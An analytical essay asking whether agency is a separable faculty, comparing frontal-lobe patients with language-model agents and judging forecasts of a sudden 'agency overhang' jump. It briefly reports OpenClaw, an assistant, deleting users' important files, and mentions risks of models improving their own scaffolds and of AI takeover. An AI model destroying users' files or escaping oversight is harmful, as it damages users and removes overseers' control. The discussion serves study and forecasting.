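# Is agency a separable part of the mind? What frontal lobe damage implies for forecasts of sudden jumps in AI

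## What agency means here, and how brain damage is used as evidence

Some people with damage to the frontal lobes, the part of the brain behind the forehead, can explain sensibly how to do a task and then fail to do it. They understand the instructions and can move normally. Some score well on intelligence tests but cannot do their jobs or run a household. Neuropsychologists, who study how brain damage changes thought and behaviour, call this the frontal lobe paradox, or the knowing-doing dissociation. Early chatbots could similarly write a plan and then fail to follow it. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) speak of a "knowing-doing gap" in language models. Because of this similarity, some forecasters expect a sudden jump in capability once developers supply whatever is missing.

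The clinical half of the comparison is thinly documented. For *The Paradox of the Frontal Lobe Paradox*, Newstead, Lewis and colleagues (2022) searched for everything written on the subject and found 28 relevant documents. Nearly half of the academic texts published since 2000 were position articles, which cited a handful of case studies from between 1936 and 1986. The reviewers still accept that ordinary tests miss many of these patients' problems. A test sets clear rules, and Ramminger, Peper and Wendt (2023) point out in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* that the examiner supplies structure and motivation that nobody supplies at home. Clinicians have also seen patients know what they should do and fail to do it within a single examination. In *The prefrontal cortex*, Levy (2023) describes patients of the neurologist François Lhermitte who grasped an examiner's hands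 after being told not to, and explained, "I know I should not take your hands, but I cannot help it."

Some of the clearest measurements of AI models come from simple games. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's small to medium-sized Gemma 2 models a row of buttons with different average payouts and 50 presses in which to earn as much as possible. A good player samples all the buttons before settling on one. The models' written reasoning was correct 87 percent of the time. Yet when it was correct, 64 percent of their actions still went to the button that had paid best so far, and with ten buttons even the larger models left about a third untried. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes a small open model moving about a grid. It gives three examples, from more than 3,000 steps, in which the model correctly reported that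 a wall blocked its way and chose that direction anyway. These examples show that the failure can happen, but not how often.

### The parts of agency

Agency here means the ability to hold a goal, plan towards it, start and keep acting, and correct course over many steps. The definition leaves out consciousness, free will and moral responsibility, and applies equally well to people and computer programs.

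Holding a goal, or goal maintenance, means keeping it in force over behaviour despite delay and distraction. Goal neglect is the failure to act on an instruction that one understands and can repeat. The psychologist John Duncan and his colleagues, whom *Towards Validation of a New Computerised Test of Goal Neglect* quotes, compared it to a requirement slipping the person's mind. It causes trouble in jobs such as cooking a meal, where several things need attention at once. The strongest coding agents now do well on this part. Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *3D GameDev Arena*, had four of them build browser games from an empty folder, in runs that averaged about 1,000 calls to the model, and found that they rarely lost track of the goal. (The games were another matter: the best agent scored 64.7 out of 100 on tests of whether they worked as specified.)

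Planning means working out a sequence of steps before taking them. Psychologists often test it with the Tower of London, a puzzle where the player moves three coloured discs between three rods to reach a target arrangement in a set number of moves. Players who start moving discs without looking ahead tend to run out of moves. Levy treats planning as a compound ability that depends on simpler operations, including keeping intermediate positions in mind and resisting the obvious first move.

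A person may have a goal and a plan and still not act. Starting to act and keeping going are therefore a separate part of agency, which some neuropsychologists call energization. Monitoring means checking results against the goal and changing course when they fall short. Language models have had marked trouble with it. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) tests agents that must choose among a large number of software tools. In more than 70 percent of the planning failures of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the agent made some progress, then left every path to a solution and did not get back to one. The models and tasks differ from those in the game-building test, so the two results do not prove that goal maintenance and monitoring can fail separately, but they do show why a single score for "agency" can hide differences between its parts.

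Psychologists have an older term, executive function, that covers much of what agency means here. It refers to the processes that direct other mental processes towards a goal. MacPherson, Gillebert and colleagues (2019), in *Intra- and Inter-individual Variability of Executive Functions*, add that it matters most in novel, complex or difficult situations. Friedman and Robbins (2021), in *The role of prefrontal cortex in cognitive control and executive function*, contrast it with habit. Their standard example is the Stroop task, in which the word RED appears in green ink and the participant has to name the ink colour. Saying "green" takes control because reading the word is the automatic response. Agency is something a person or machine can do, whereas executive functions are the processes that psychologists believe make it possible in people. A program might achieve agency through quite different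 processes.

### The frontal lobes and their connections

The frontal lobes lie in front of the central sulcus, a groove that runs down each side of the brain. The strip next to the groove controls the muscles. The prefrontal cortex, the part that matters for agency, lies in front of the motor areas. Levy cites an old estimate that it makes up as much as 29 percent of the surface of the human cortex, compared with 17 percent in chimpanzees and 11.5 percent in rhesus monkeys.

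Four regional names recur in the literature:

- The lateral region is the outer side. It supports planning and working memory, the holding and manipulating of information over seconds.
- The medial region is the inner face, where the two halves of the brain meet. It includes the anterior cingulate cortex, which helps detect errors and conflicts between possible responses.
- The orbital region sits above the eye sockets and has close links with structures that handle emotion and reward. People with damage to the orbital and medial regions can state social conventions accurately and then break them, according to *Specialized areas for value updating and goal selection*.
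- The frontopolar region is the foremost tip, and is much larger in humans than in other apes. Researchers agree that it matters for abstract thought and, as *Organization of the Human Frontal Pole Revealed by Large-Scale DTI-Based Connectivity* notes, agree on little about how it works.

None of these regions works alone. The lateral prefrontal cortex is strongly connected to the parietal cortex, which lies behind the central sulcus towards the top of the head. Parts of both belong to the multiple-demand network, a group of frontal and parietal regions that become active during almost any kind of hard task. MacPherson and colleagues report that activity in this network is associated with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems rather than use learned knowledge.

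The prefrontal cortex also forms loops with the basal ganglia, clusters of cells deep inside the brain. Signals run from a patch of prefrontal cortex to the striatum (the input side of the basal ganglia), through the output side to the thalamus, and back to the same patch. Damage anywhere along a loop can produce the same symptoms as damage to the cortex itself, and sometimes worse ones. For example, Levy notes that injury to the upper front part of the caudate nucleus, which is in the striatum, impairs working memory and leaves people apathetic. A patient with intact frontal lobes can therefore behave like a "frontal" patient, so "executive" does not reliably mean "frontal".

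### How researchers reason from damage

A lesion is a damaged area of the brain. Lesions can show which areas an ability depends on. A brain scan of a healthy volunteer shows which areas are active during a task, but the task may not require all of them. If people reliably lose an ability when a certain area is damaged, that area was necessary, at least for the way they used to do it.

The oldest method is studying a single case. In the nineteenth century Paul Broca linked the loss of language in a patient known as Tan to damage in the left half of the brain, and neurologists still begin with single cases when a syndrome is rare. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) sets out the assumptions behind the method: healthy minds share the same basic components, damage can disable one component without reorganising the others, and the components are partly independent. Advocates of single-case studies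 distrust averages because no two injuries are alike, so the average of several patients' impairments may not match any one patient.

Group studies give up some of that detail to include more patients. Researchers group patients by the site of their damage and compare their scores. *Lesion mapping in neuropsychological research* (Moore, Demeyere and colleagues, 2023) describes one such study, which grouped 199 combat veterans by whether their wounds reached the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the upper part of the prefrontal cortex's outer side. Veterans with damage there were worse at maintaining and manipulating information in working memory. However, such broad groupings obscure real differences in the location of damage.

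Lesion mapping locates damage more precisely. Software divides a standard brain image into thousands of small cubes, called voxels. For each voxel, researchers compare patients whose damage includes it with those whose damage does not, then correct for the number of comparisons and the size of the lesions. This produces a map of where damage goes with a deficit. Moore and colleagues warn of two distortions. Strokes follow the blood vessels, so they tend to damage neighbouring areas together, and a voxel can be wrongly linked to a deficit because it is often damaged alongside the area responsible. And where a function depends on several areas, each patient with damage to only one of them counts as evidence against the others, so the method can miss them all. *The return of the lesion for localization and therapy* reports that, with samples in the hundreds, researchers have found that many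 deficits fit a connected network better than any single location.

Whatever the method, the argument usually relies on dissociations. In a single dissociation, damage impairs one ability and spares another. For example, an experimenter hides food from a rhesus monkey in one of two wells, lowers a screen for five or ten seconds, and then lets the monkey choose. Monkeys with dorsolateral prefrontal lesions choose at random, but do well if there is no delay. The lesion may have destroyed a separate system for bridging delays, or it may have weakened an all-purpose system, which would fail the version with a delay first because that version is harder.

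A double dissociation, in which a second patient shows the reverse pattern, partly answers this objection. After surgery on both temporal lobes, patient HM could repeat six digits but could not form new long-term memories. Patient KF, after a head injury, could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. Long-term memory therefore cannot be merely the harder task, because KF could do it despite his poor short-term recall.

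Davies takes the exact form of this argument from the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice. Suppose one system performs both tasks, and performance on either never improves as damage to the system increases. Then the patient with less damage must do at least as well as the other on both. If patient A beats patient B on one task while B beats A on the other, this explanation fails, but others remain possible. For example, two people with blind spots in different parts of the visual field form a perfect double dissociation, though nobody would say each part has its own faculty. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites a long literature in which networks without separable components also produce double dissociations. Davies concludes that a double dissociation can favor one theory over another but cannot prove it, which seems right.

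By this standard, the frontal lobe paradox alone is only a single dissociation, which may arise just because organising a week is harder than describing how to organise one. A double dissociation would also require people who have lost language or knowledge but still pursue their goals competently.

### How language models become agents

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with up to trillions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train it to predict each word or word fragment in an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual continuations more probable. In this stage, called pretraining, the model learns language and facts. Developers then turn it into a chatbot by training it further on sample conversations and on people's ratings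 of its answers. Little of this training requires the model to carry a task through to the end.

In reinforcement learning, a model in some state *s* takes an action *a* and receives a reward, and the cycle repeats. Training adjusts the model's policy, written π(*a* | *s*), which is the probability that it takes each action in each state, to maximize the total reward. A model that reasons well but then chooses the wrong action loses reward, so over many rounds training makes that mistake less likely. When Schmied and colleagues trained Gemma 2 this way, the models explored more and the knowing-doing gap narrowed, although their exploration remained suboptimal.

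A scaffold is the software around a language model that gives it tools, memory and a loop in which to act, without changing the model's weights. The scaffold sends the model the goal and a record of events so far, and the model replies with an action, such as a command to run. The scaffold carries out the command, adds the result to the record and sends everything back. A scaffold can also make up for particular weaknesses. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a model may write a correct algorithm but make mistakes when working through the steps alone, a problem that disappears if a separate program executes the algorithm. Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs of coding agents and observed that periodic reminders of the plan reduced departures from it. Carers give patients with goal neglect roughly the same kind of help.

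The evaluation organisation METR measures AI progress by time horizon, the length of task that a model completes in half its attempts. Length here means the time a skilled person needs, so a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the work, and the model itself may need only minutes. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on 170 tasks, mostly in software, which took from a second to around 30 hours. They then had each model attempt the same tasks inside a scaffold and fitted a curve to its successes and failures. In its simplest form the curve is *p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β), where *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the human time, β is the steepness of the decline, and *h* is the horizon, the value of *t* at which *p* is one half. The measure does not isolate agency. Kwa and colleagues say that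 their tasks of under a minute require knowledge but no agency, while the longer ones require both, and they credit the growth in horizons to better reasoning and tool use as well as better recovery from mistakes.

### Removable and addable

The comparison between patients and language models conflates two questions. One is whether a system can lose agency while the rest stays intact. The other is whether someone can add agency to a finished system without rebuilding the rest.

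Forecasts of a sudden jump in AI depend on adding agency to a model, but brain lesions provide evidence about removing it. One of the working assumptions Davies lists, from the psychologist Max Coltheart, is that brain damage "can subtract from the system, but cannot add to it". The forecasts also assume an agency overhang, a gap between what a model knows or can do in short tasks and what it can carry out as an agent. If agency can be added on its own and the overhang is large, one improvement could release a great deal of unused ability. If developers have to rebuild the rest of the model to supply agency, capability will rise only as fast as they rebuild it.

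Even if brain damage can remove agency and spare other abilities, it might not be possible to add agency to a system that developed without it. A patient learned to speak, read and do a job over decades in which the frontal lobes were working, and they guided the development of the abilities that survive the injury. The mathematician David Mumford, who believes that language models lack a frontal lobe, stresses that the human one comes into use slowly. His *AIs and Humans with Agency* (2026) describes some 20 years of development, during which the long-distance connections between the frontal lobes and the rest of the brain gradually become insulated. A language model's knowledge did not develop this way. It may or may not be in a form that a newly attached planner could use, and evidence from patients cannot settle the question.

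Conversely, developers might add agency through reinforcement learning, which can change weights throughout the network, and then find no part whose removal would eliminate only agency. This case also shows that "addable" has no sharp boundary. A scaffold clearly adds agency without rebuilding the model. Reinforcement learning also starts from a finished model but alters it, and the more it does so, the less accurate it is to call agency "addable".

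Researchers hold four views of agency, which give different answers to the two questions. The first, held by Mumford, is that agency is a separate system that people have and language models lack. Others think it is general problem-solving ability at work, so a patient who cannot organise a day has lost some fluid intelligence. A third group uses "agency" as a collective name for several functions, each of which can fail or improve without the others. A fourth group believes that agency arises from interactions among many parts across the whole system, with no particular part in control.

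## The view that agency is a separate system that language models lack

The idea that agency is a separate system is much older than language models. In *Attention to Action*, Norman and Shallice (1980) proposed that two mechanisms control what people do. One handles familiar actions by letting learned routines compete for control of behaviour. The other, a supervisor, intervenes when those routines would produce the wrong action. People who think language models lack agency usually have something like this division in mind.

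### Habits and their supervisor

Norman and Shallice call a learned routine a schema. Making coffee is a schema, and it contains smaller ones such as boiling water and stirring. Each schema has a level of activation, which rises when the person sees things that usually go with the routine or when a larger routine requires it. Competing schemas reduce each other's activation, and the most active one controls behaviour. Norman and Shallice call this process contention scheduling. It needs no deliberate thought, so people can make coffee while talking about something else.

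The supervisory system influences action only by raising or lowering the activation of particular schemas. Contention scheduling still selects which schemas run. Norman and Shallice think people need the supervisory system when an action is new or poorly learned, when a mistake would be dangerous, and when a task requires planning. They argue that most conflicts arise when an action starts, rather than while it is under way. On their account, will is the use of attention to bias the competition between schemas.

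Suppose a woman who takes sugar in her coffee every morning is making a cup for a guest who doesn't. Once the cup is full, habit and the sight of the sugar bowl give "add sugar" an activation of 8, against 6 for "carry the cup to the table" (the numbers are made up). The supervisor subtracts 4 from "add sugar", so she carries the cup to the table. Without the supervisor, "add sugar" would remain the stronger of the two, and she would add it. She would have lost only the subtraction, so she could still say that her guest takes no sugar and still make every movement that coffee requires.

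Healthy people make the same mistake when they are distracted. In *Contention Scheduling and the Control of Routine Activities*, Cooper and Shallice later built a computer model of the routine level, in which schemas compete within a hierarchy. They related the model to both these minor lapses and the more severe breakdowns that follow some kinds of brain damage.

Losing the supervisor should cause two opposite problems. When one schema is already strong, it suppresses competing schemas and nothing interrupts it. The woman might add a second spoonful of sugar, and then a third. Neurologists call this perseveration, and they often see it with rules as well as movements. In a common test, people sort cards by colour until the examiner, without warning, changes the rule to shape. Some patients with frontal damage go on sorting by colour, even though the examiner keeps telling them they are wrong.

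When no schema is strong, a patient without a working supervisor may act on whatever is in view. A healthy person who sees a jug and a glass on a doctor's desk leaves them alone, but the patient may pour some water and drink it, thirsty or not. Lhermitte used the term "utilisation behaviour" for patients' use of whatever object someone puts in front of them, without being asked. In the model, the sight of the glass activates the drinking schema, and neither a rival schema nor the supervisor suppresses it.

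One strength of the model is that a single loss explains both rigid and distractible behaviour, sometimes in the same patient. But the evidence from utilisation behaviour is ambiguous. When an examiner silently sets a comb in front of a patient, the patient might use it because they think they are being invited to, rather than because they can't resist. Explaining both kinds of behaviour also doesn't require a dedicated supervisor, since anything that weakened a person's hold on the current goal would let habits and nearby objects determine what they do.

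In this model, agency is a part that can be removed. The model also gives some reason to think that agency could be added, although Norman and Shallice were not discussing machines. Their supervisor affects everything else only by turning schemas up or down, so an engineer who had only the routine level could leave it unchanged and build something to make the right adjustments. The hard part is working out which adjustments are right. To suppress the sugar, a supervisor has to recognise that this cup is for the guest and that the guest's preference outweighs the usual recipe, and that takes a good deal of ordinary knowledge. The theory is much more exact about when people need a supervisor than about how the supervisor works such things out.

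### Language models as habit without a supervisor

On this view, an early chatbot resembles contention scheduling for words. The text so far makes some continuations more likely than others. The chatbot has no separate system to check them against a goal, so the user does the checking.

Seth Herd, who had spent about 20 years studying how the brain produces executive function, made this argument in 2023. He compared language models to a person with excellent automatic language but no executive function and no memory for particular events. In this comparison, the user supplied the missing executive function by choosing the goal, wording the request, judging the answer and trying again if it was poor. An examiner does much the same for a patient during a test.

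Programmers had just released AutoGPT and BabyAGI, scaffolds that let OpenAI's GPT-4 do some of this for itself. When a user gave AutoGPT a goal, a scripted prompt had the model break it into subgoals, and the model then chose an action for each one, such as a web search. After each action, the scaffold called the model again to check whether the action had achieved the subgoal, and either tried again or moved on. AutoGPT worked poorly. Herd noticed that it got stuck in loops and wandered off its task, and he likened this to damage to the prefrontal cortex and basal ganglia. Norman and Shallice's model predicts the same two kinds of failure.

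Herd thought the remedies were fairly obvious. The scaffold could prompt the model to check whether its recent steps seemed repetitive, and could periodically restate its long-term goal. He also expected improvements to compound, because a better memory would give the executive access to what had worked before, and a better executive would select more relevant memories. He declined to give dates but did not expect long delays.

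The phrase "agency overhang" comes from the same months. *The Agency Overhang* (2023), by Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety researcher, defines agency as the ability to make and carry out complex plans, such as running a software company or a cancer research programme. GPT-4 was already better than people at some quick mental tasks but had little of this ability. Ladish warned that the gap might close suddenly during a training run, or over a few weeks or months as people improved their scaffolds. He argued that any fast transition would be dangerous, whichever way it happened, because it would give agency to a system that already had superhuman abilities, and people might not see it coming.

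Ladish worried about scaffolds partly because most of them worked with any language model. A developer could test a new model, find it harmless, and release it to people who would plug it into a scaffold the developer had never tried. Improving a scaffold also took little computing power, so a model that was good at programming might improve its own, although he thought the models of 2023 were too weak for that. He proposed that developers stop training more powerful models and study agency in weaker ones, starting with GPT-3. He did not want anyone to close the overhang by rushing to build agents.

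Ladish described a risk without giving a probability, but Herd predicted a discontinuity in capabilities, though he said it might be slightly blurred because an agent could half work before it worked well. When someone asked him whether all the attempts to build agents should already have used up much of the overhang, he replied that hardly any of them had worked, so it was all still there. This reasoning is hard to test, because scaffolds that succeed count as releasing the overhang and scaffolds that fail count as leaving it in place. It becomes testable only if someone says how much effort should be enough to release the overhang.

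It is also unclear what language models are supposed to lack. AutoGPT's supervisor was GPT-4 with a different prompt. If such an arrangement eventually worked, the model must already have had the necessary judgement and lacked only the occasion to use it. Ladish seems to have believed something close to this, since he wrote of "latent planning ability" that scaffolds could draw out. That still allows for an overhang, and arguably makes a sudden jump more likely, because releasing an ability should be quicker than building one. But saying that models have unused judgement is different from saying that they lack a part that people have. It also makes them unlike patients with frontal damage, who do not generally recover when someone asks them whether they are repeating themselves.

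### Proposals for building the missing part

Three years later, the comparison with patients had moved from forum posts into research papers. In *Beyond Scaling*, Tian, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe patients with prefrontal damage who know what to do but fail to do it, and they place the leading language models in "precisely this pathological state". In their view, ten years of training ever larger models has produced the equivalent of the posterior cortex, the rear part of the brain that handles perception and, in their account, stored knowledge. They argue that more pretraining will not produce agency and that engineers have to build it as a separate executive layer.

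The layer Tian and colleagues want is an elaborate scaffold. It would manage the agent's plans, memory, skills and tools, and developers could swap the language model underneath it. They give priority to a module, named after the anterior cingulate cortex, that detects and corrects conflicts and drift from the goal. The paper's main thesis, which the neurology is meant to support, is that the layer should run on the user's own phone or computer, close to the files and sensors it works with. They concede that the analogy concerns function, not anatomy, and that it has to support only the split between knowledge and executive control.

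The evidence that Tian and colleagues give about language models does not support even that much. The clinical dissociation is real, but their description of current models is too sweeping. The coding agents that Bai and colleagues tested rarely lost track of their goal in runs of about 1,000 calls. Tian and colleagues' most striking comparison is between WideSeek-R1, which has 4 billion parameters (weights), and DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion. The two perform about equally well on benchmarks of tool use and information-seeking. In WideSeek-R1, a lead agent assigns parts of a search to other agents and merges what they find, so the result does suggest that organisation can make up for size. But its developers used reinforcement learning to train it for this work, so some of the executive skill is in the weights. Tian and colleagues say more pretraining will not produce that skill there,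 but the comparison cannot show that it needs a separate layer.

*The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that a separate layer will work smoothly. Brains evolved to control bodies through constant feedback, and prediction is a by-product of that control. Developers of AI agents instead train a model to predict text and then add software to control it. This division makes it easier to change tools and oversee the system, but everything that matters for control has to cross the boundary between model and software, which becomes a bottleneck. Norman and Shallice's narrow channel therefore looks less convenient, because a supervisor that receives only what the language model writes down may not be able to detect which habit needs suppressing.

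Mumford takes the anatomy more literally than Tian and colleagues do. He suggests that different parts of the prefrontal cortex assemble plans, manage subgoals, compare alternatives and detect errors, though he calls this assignment of roles conjectural. He wants to copy the brain's overall layout, with one central language model doing the work of the rear of the brain and many separate agents connected to it, each acting as a frontal lobe for a particular job. He calls this a Shesha architecture, after a many-headed serpent in Hindu mythology. He doubts that the deep learning behind today's models is suited to choosing sequences of actions, and suggests that the planning modules might use JEPA, a design from the AI researcher Yann LeCun's group. A JEPA system learns to predict how its actions will change a simplified description of the world, and can then search for actions that lead from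 the present state to a desired one.

None of this would be quick. Mumford thinks the largest problem is training data for the planning modules. A game-playing program can learn by playing itself millions of times, but office life has no equivalent, and he wonders, without much hope, whether novels might help. He expects each agent to start as an apprentice and learn its colleagues' jobs, personalities and past dealings.

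Mumford's examples of failure fit his theory less well than he implies. In an experiment at Anthropic, its model Claude ran an office vending machine. When an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, Claude ordered a stock of them that did not sell. OpenClaw, a personal assistant program with access to its users' accounts, deleted important files and answered emails in the wrong tone. Both systems pursued goals persistently enough to cause damage, but they misjudged what people wanted. Mumford himself concludes that even routine computer work takes a lot of background knowledge. This supports teaching models more about office work, but it is weak evidence that they lack a frontal lobe.

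Boddy and Joseph (2025), writing about law and policy in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, adopt a similar premise. They define agency as a property independent of intelligence, with three dimensions: how rigidly a system keeps to its preferences, how far it proceeds without asking for help, and how persistently it pursues a goal despite obstacles. They object that current benchmarks mix agency with intelligence, and they want regulators to limit agency alone, with stricter limits for riskier uses.

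To make that possible, they propose "agency sliders". As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, *h*, that represents the text so far. Researchers would run the model through many situations that call for more or less of a trait such as persistence, and find the direction *v* in which *h* shifts between them. During use, the software would replace *h* with *h* + α*v*. A separate detector would measure the current level of persistence, and the software would adjust α until the reading matched the chosen setting. Other researchers had already done something similar with a chatbot's internal estimate of its user's age, gender, education and social class. Boddy and Joseph have not yet built their version.

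If the sliders worked, they would be the closest thing in a machine to a clean lesion. Turning persistence down should make an agent give up sooner without making its answers to exam questions worse. But such a result would show only that agency can vary separately, not that it has its own system. A model's estimate of a user's age also has a direction, and nobody supposes that there is an age module. Both papers call agency separate from intelligence, but Boddy and Joseph look for it inside the language model, while Tian and colleagues say it has to come from outside.

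### Soon, or not until someone has a new idea

By 2025 people were using the same premise to support opposite forecasts. Herd still thought human-level AI was fairly close. In a comment under *A Bear Case*, a post by the alignment researcher Thane Ruthenis, he wrote that the language model itself needed no further improvement. He compared it to a genius with severe amnesia and very poor executive function, who would be almost useless in a job. He said the model needed counterparts to the prefrontal cortex, the hippocampus (for remembering single events) and the basal ganglia (for choosing something better than the first idea that comes to mind). He thought reinforcement learning was already supplying most of the executive function for tasks where a computer could check the answers. He had also become more cautious about speed, and expected that progress from human-level to superhuman ability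 might take years.

Ruthenis (2025) agreed that models lacked agency but drew the opposite conclusion. He defined agency as the ability to stay on target even when a task becomes much more complicated than anything the system has memorised. He thought language models had memorised more patterns than before but were no better at staying on target than GPT-3.5 had been in 2022. He expected them to become useful tools and nothing more. Then, probably in the 2030s, someone would find a different approach, and by default humanity would be dead within a year. He too therefore expected a sudden jump, but after a long stall. He gave his overall picture an 80 percent chance of being right.

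Herd took the failed scaffolds to mean that the overhang was untouched, while Ruthenis thought that if a model had any seed of agency, even the crude AutoGPT of 2023 would have brought it out. He pointed out that asking a model to think step by step had improved its reasoning almost at once, while no one had found that telling it to be "madly obsessed with your goal" made it a better agent. One commenter replied that this misread the history of reasoning. Simple prompts had produced only short chains of thought. Long, productive ones appeared after developers trained models on problems with checkable answers, and about 1,000 worked examples then proved enough to bring them out in another model. Evidently, a model can have a latent ability for some time before anyone finds the training that elicits it. This seems a good answer to the argument from AutoGPT, though it does not show that the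 models had latent agency too.

Ruthenis's separate argument against training was that reinforcement learning can only reward successes the model already stumbles on. If a task takes 40 choices, the model gets each one right half the time, and no mistake can be undone, it will succeed about once in a trillion attempts, which is too rarely to learn from. Commenters suggested starting with short tasks and lengthening them gradually, so that the model always succeeds often enough to improve. Ruthenis predicted that this would fail beyond some length, because it would only draw out abilities the model already had, and that each extension would need steeply more computing power. Time horizons have kept lengthening since then, which is some evidence against a forecast of a stall.

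Of these writers, only Ruthenis listed observations that would change his mind. *Beyond Scaling* promises falsifiable predictions in its abstract but never gives any. The tests below for the other writers follow from their arguments, but they did not propose them.

| Who | What would support the claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Ladish | A model good only at short tasks becomes able to run long projects within weeks or months | Ability at long tasks grows over years, in step with ability at short ones |
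| Herd, in 2023 | Better memory and self-checking greatly lengthen the tasks that an unchanged model can finish | Well-funded scaffolds add little, and most gains come from new models |
| Ruthenis | Agents keep failing outside familiar kinds of task until a new approach appears | Models play unfamiliar games well without training on games, or agents build large, original programs without help |
| Tian and colleagues | On long tasks, a small model in a good scaffold beats a far larger one in a plain scaffold, with no special training | More pretraining is enough to make models competent agents |
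| Mumford | Separately trained planning modules let a language model work well with colleagues | A single network learns to do so through ordinary training |
| Boddy and Joseph | Turning down persistence leaves problem-solving scores unchanged | The scores fall along with persistence |

Ruthenis also said he would reconsider if models scored well on the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous unsolved questions in mathematics, or if competent people began taking their research directions from AI. A reader objected that the matter would already be settled by then, and Ruthenis agreed that the complaint was valid.

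Ruthenis may not belong with the others. When commenters pressed him on why training would fail, he said that a language model represents a problem as an overlap of patterns it has learned, which he called crystallised intelligence, and cannot build a compact new understanding from first principles, which he called fluid intelligence. On his account, a system that could build such an understanding would automatically stay on target. What he calls agency is then the ability to solve new problems, not a separate supervisor that language models lack.

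## The view that agency is general problem-solving ability at work

John Duncan, the psychologist who named goal neglect, reached a similar conclusion about people decades before Ruthenis wrote about language models. He started from the old finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little in common. The psychologist Charles Spearman had called the common factor *g*, for general intelligence. Duncan proposed that *g* largely reflects the control functions of the frontal lobes. On his account, holding a goal and organising behaviour around it are a large part of intelligence, rather than the work of a separate supervisor.

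### Breaking a task into steps

Complex activities consist of simpler steps, and *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex* describes the need for a flexible control structure that can select, modify and assemble each step on demand. In Duncan's theory, the multiple-demand network meets this need by breaking the problem into parts, holding the information needed for the current part, and then replacing it with the information for the next. *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence* (Duncan, Schramm and colleagues, 2012) calls the resulting structure a mental control program.

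Bhandari and Duncan (2013), in *Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour*, give the example of driving to work, which people divide into finding the keys, locking the door and so on. Someone looking for the keys can ignore the route. The paper draws on early AI research, which found that a program choosing among possible actions soon has too many to search unless it divides the problem. For example, ten yes-or-no decisions have 1,024 possible combinations, but if they split into two independent groups of five, each group has only 32.

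Tests of fluid intelligence require the same kind of division. In the Culture Fair, a test of visual puzzles, an item may show a grid of shapes with one missing. The right answer might have to match the pattern in shape, elongation and shading, but the instructions don't mention any of these. The test-taker has to notice each one, work it out, and remember the result while working out the next. Duncan thinks someone who does this badly will also have trouble organising an unfamiliar task, for the same reason.

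Duncan agrees with Norman and Shallice that control depends on particular brain tissue and matters most when an activity is new. According to *Spatiotemporal characterisation of information coding in the multiple demand network*, the more of the multiple demand network an injury destroys, the more fluid intelligence the patient loses, while damage to nearby language areas has no such effect. But unlike Norman and Shallice, Duncan thinks the patient has lost some general problem-solving ability, and that the disorganised behaviour is one result.

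### Why standard IQ tests missed the loss

The obvious objection is that some patients with severe frontal symptoms have high IQs. Duncan answers by pointing to how psychologists build IQ tests. The test clinicians use most, the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale (WAIS), averages scores on many subtests, including vocabulary and general knowledge. The average is a good measure of *g* even though each subtest may be a poor one, just as the average of 100 rough measurements is better than any one of them.

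This works in healthy people partly because those who are good at solving new problems have usually learned more. After a brain injury, a patient can still know the words and facts they learned before it, so the average can stay high even though their ability to solve new problems has fallen.

*The central executive component of working memory*, Duncan's interim report to the US Air Force, describes three patients with major frontal damage and clear behavioural problems. Their WAIS IQs were 126, 130 and 128, but their Culture Fair scores were 87, 109 and 99, about 30 points lower on average.

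Duncan had chosen these patients because their WAIS scores were high, and people chosen for a high score on one test usually score somewhat lower on another. This effect is unlikely to explain such a large drop. If the two tests correlated at 0.7, people averaging 128 on the WAIS would average about 120 on the Culture Fair, but these patients averaged 98. Duncan also tested seven patients with frontal head injuries whom he had not selected for high IQ. They scored 11 points lower on the Culture Fair than healthy people matched for age, sex, social class and reading ability. A later paper, *Fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* (Duncan, Burgess and Emslie, 1995), reported losses of 20 to 60 points in fluid intelligence among patients with superior WAIS scores.

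The third edition of the WAIS added a set of visual puzzles, Matrix Reasoning, to measure fluid intelligence better, which allowed Duncan's explanation to be tested on a larger scale. *Is the prefrontal cortex important for fluid intelligence?* (2008) compared 80 patients with prefrontal damage to 80 with damage elsewhere, and the prefrontal patients scored no worse. This result seriously challenges Duncan's explanation, unless the puzzles are a poor measure of fluid intelligence.

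### Neglecting a rule one can recite

Clinicians had long seen patients with frontal lobe damage describe an instruction correctly and then ignore it, but only occasionally. The neuropsychologist Alexander Luria told patients to raise a hand when a light came on. When it did, some said they must raise their hand but didn't move. *Intelligence and the frontal lobe* (Duncan, Emslie and colleagues, 1996) used a task that produced this kind of failure reliably enough to study.

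In each trial, 13 pairs of characters appeared in the middle of a screen, one pair every 0.4 seconds. The two characters in a pair were side by side, and some characters were letters while others were digits. Participants had to read out the letters on one side and ignore everything else. They started on the side given by the words WATCH LEFT or WATCH RIGHT at the start of the trial. Between the tenth and eleventh pairs, a plus or minus sign appeared for a fifth of a second. Plus meant watch the right from then on, and minus meant watch the left, so participants had to switch sides on half the trials.

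In the interim report, Duncan gives results for 90 healthy adults with an average age of 41. Most learned the task quickly, but 15 ignored the sign throughout the first 12 trials, and 14 of those stayed on the side where they had started. Before the test, the experimenter had made sure that everyone could explain the rule, and two pieces of paper lay on the table as reminders, with MINUS on the left and PLUS on the right. After the 12 trials, all 15 could still state the rule correctly. Five of the seven patients with frontal head injuries also failed the task.

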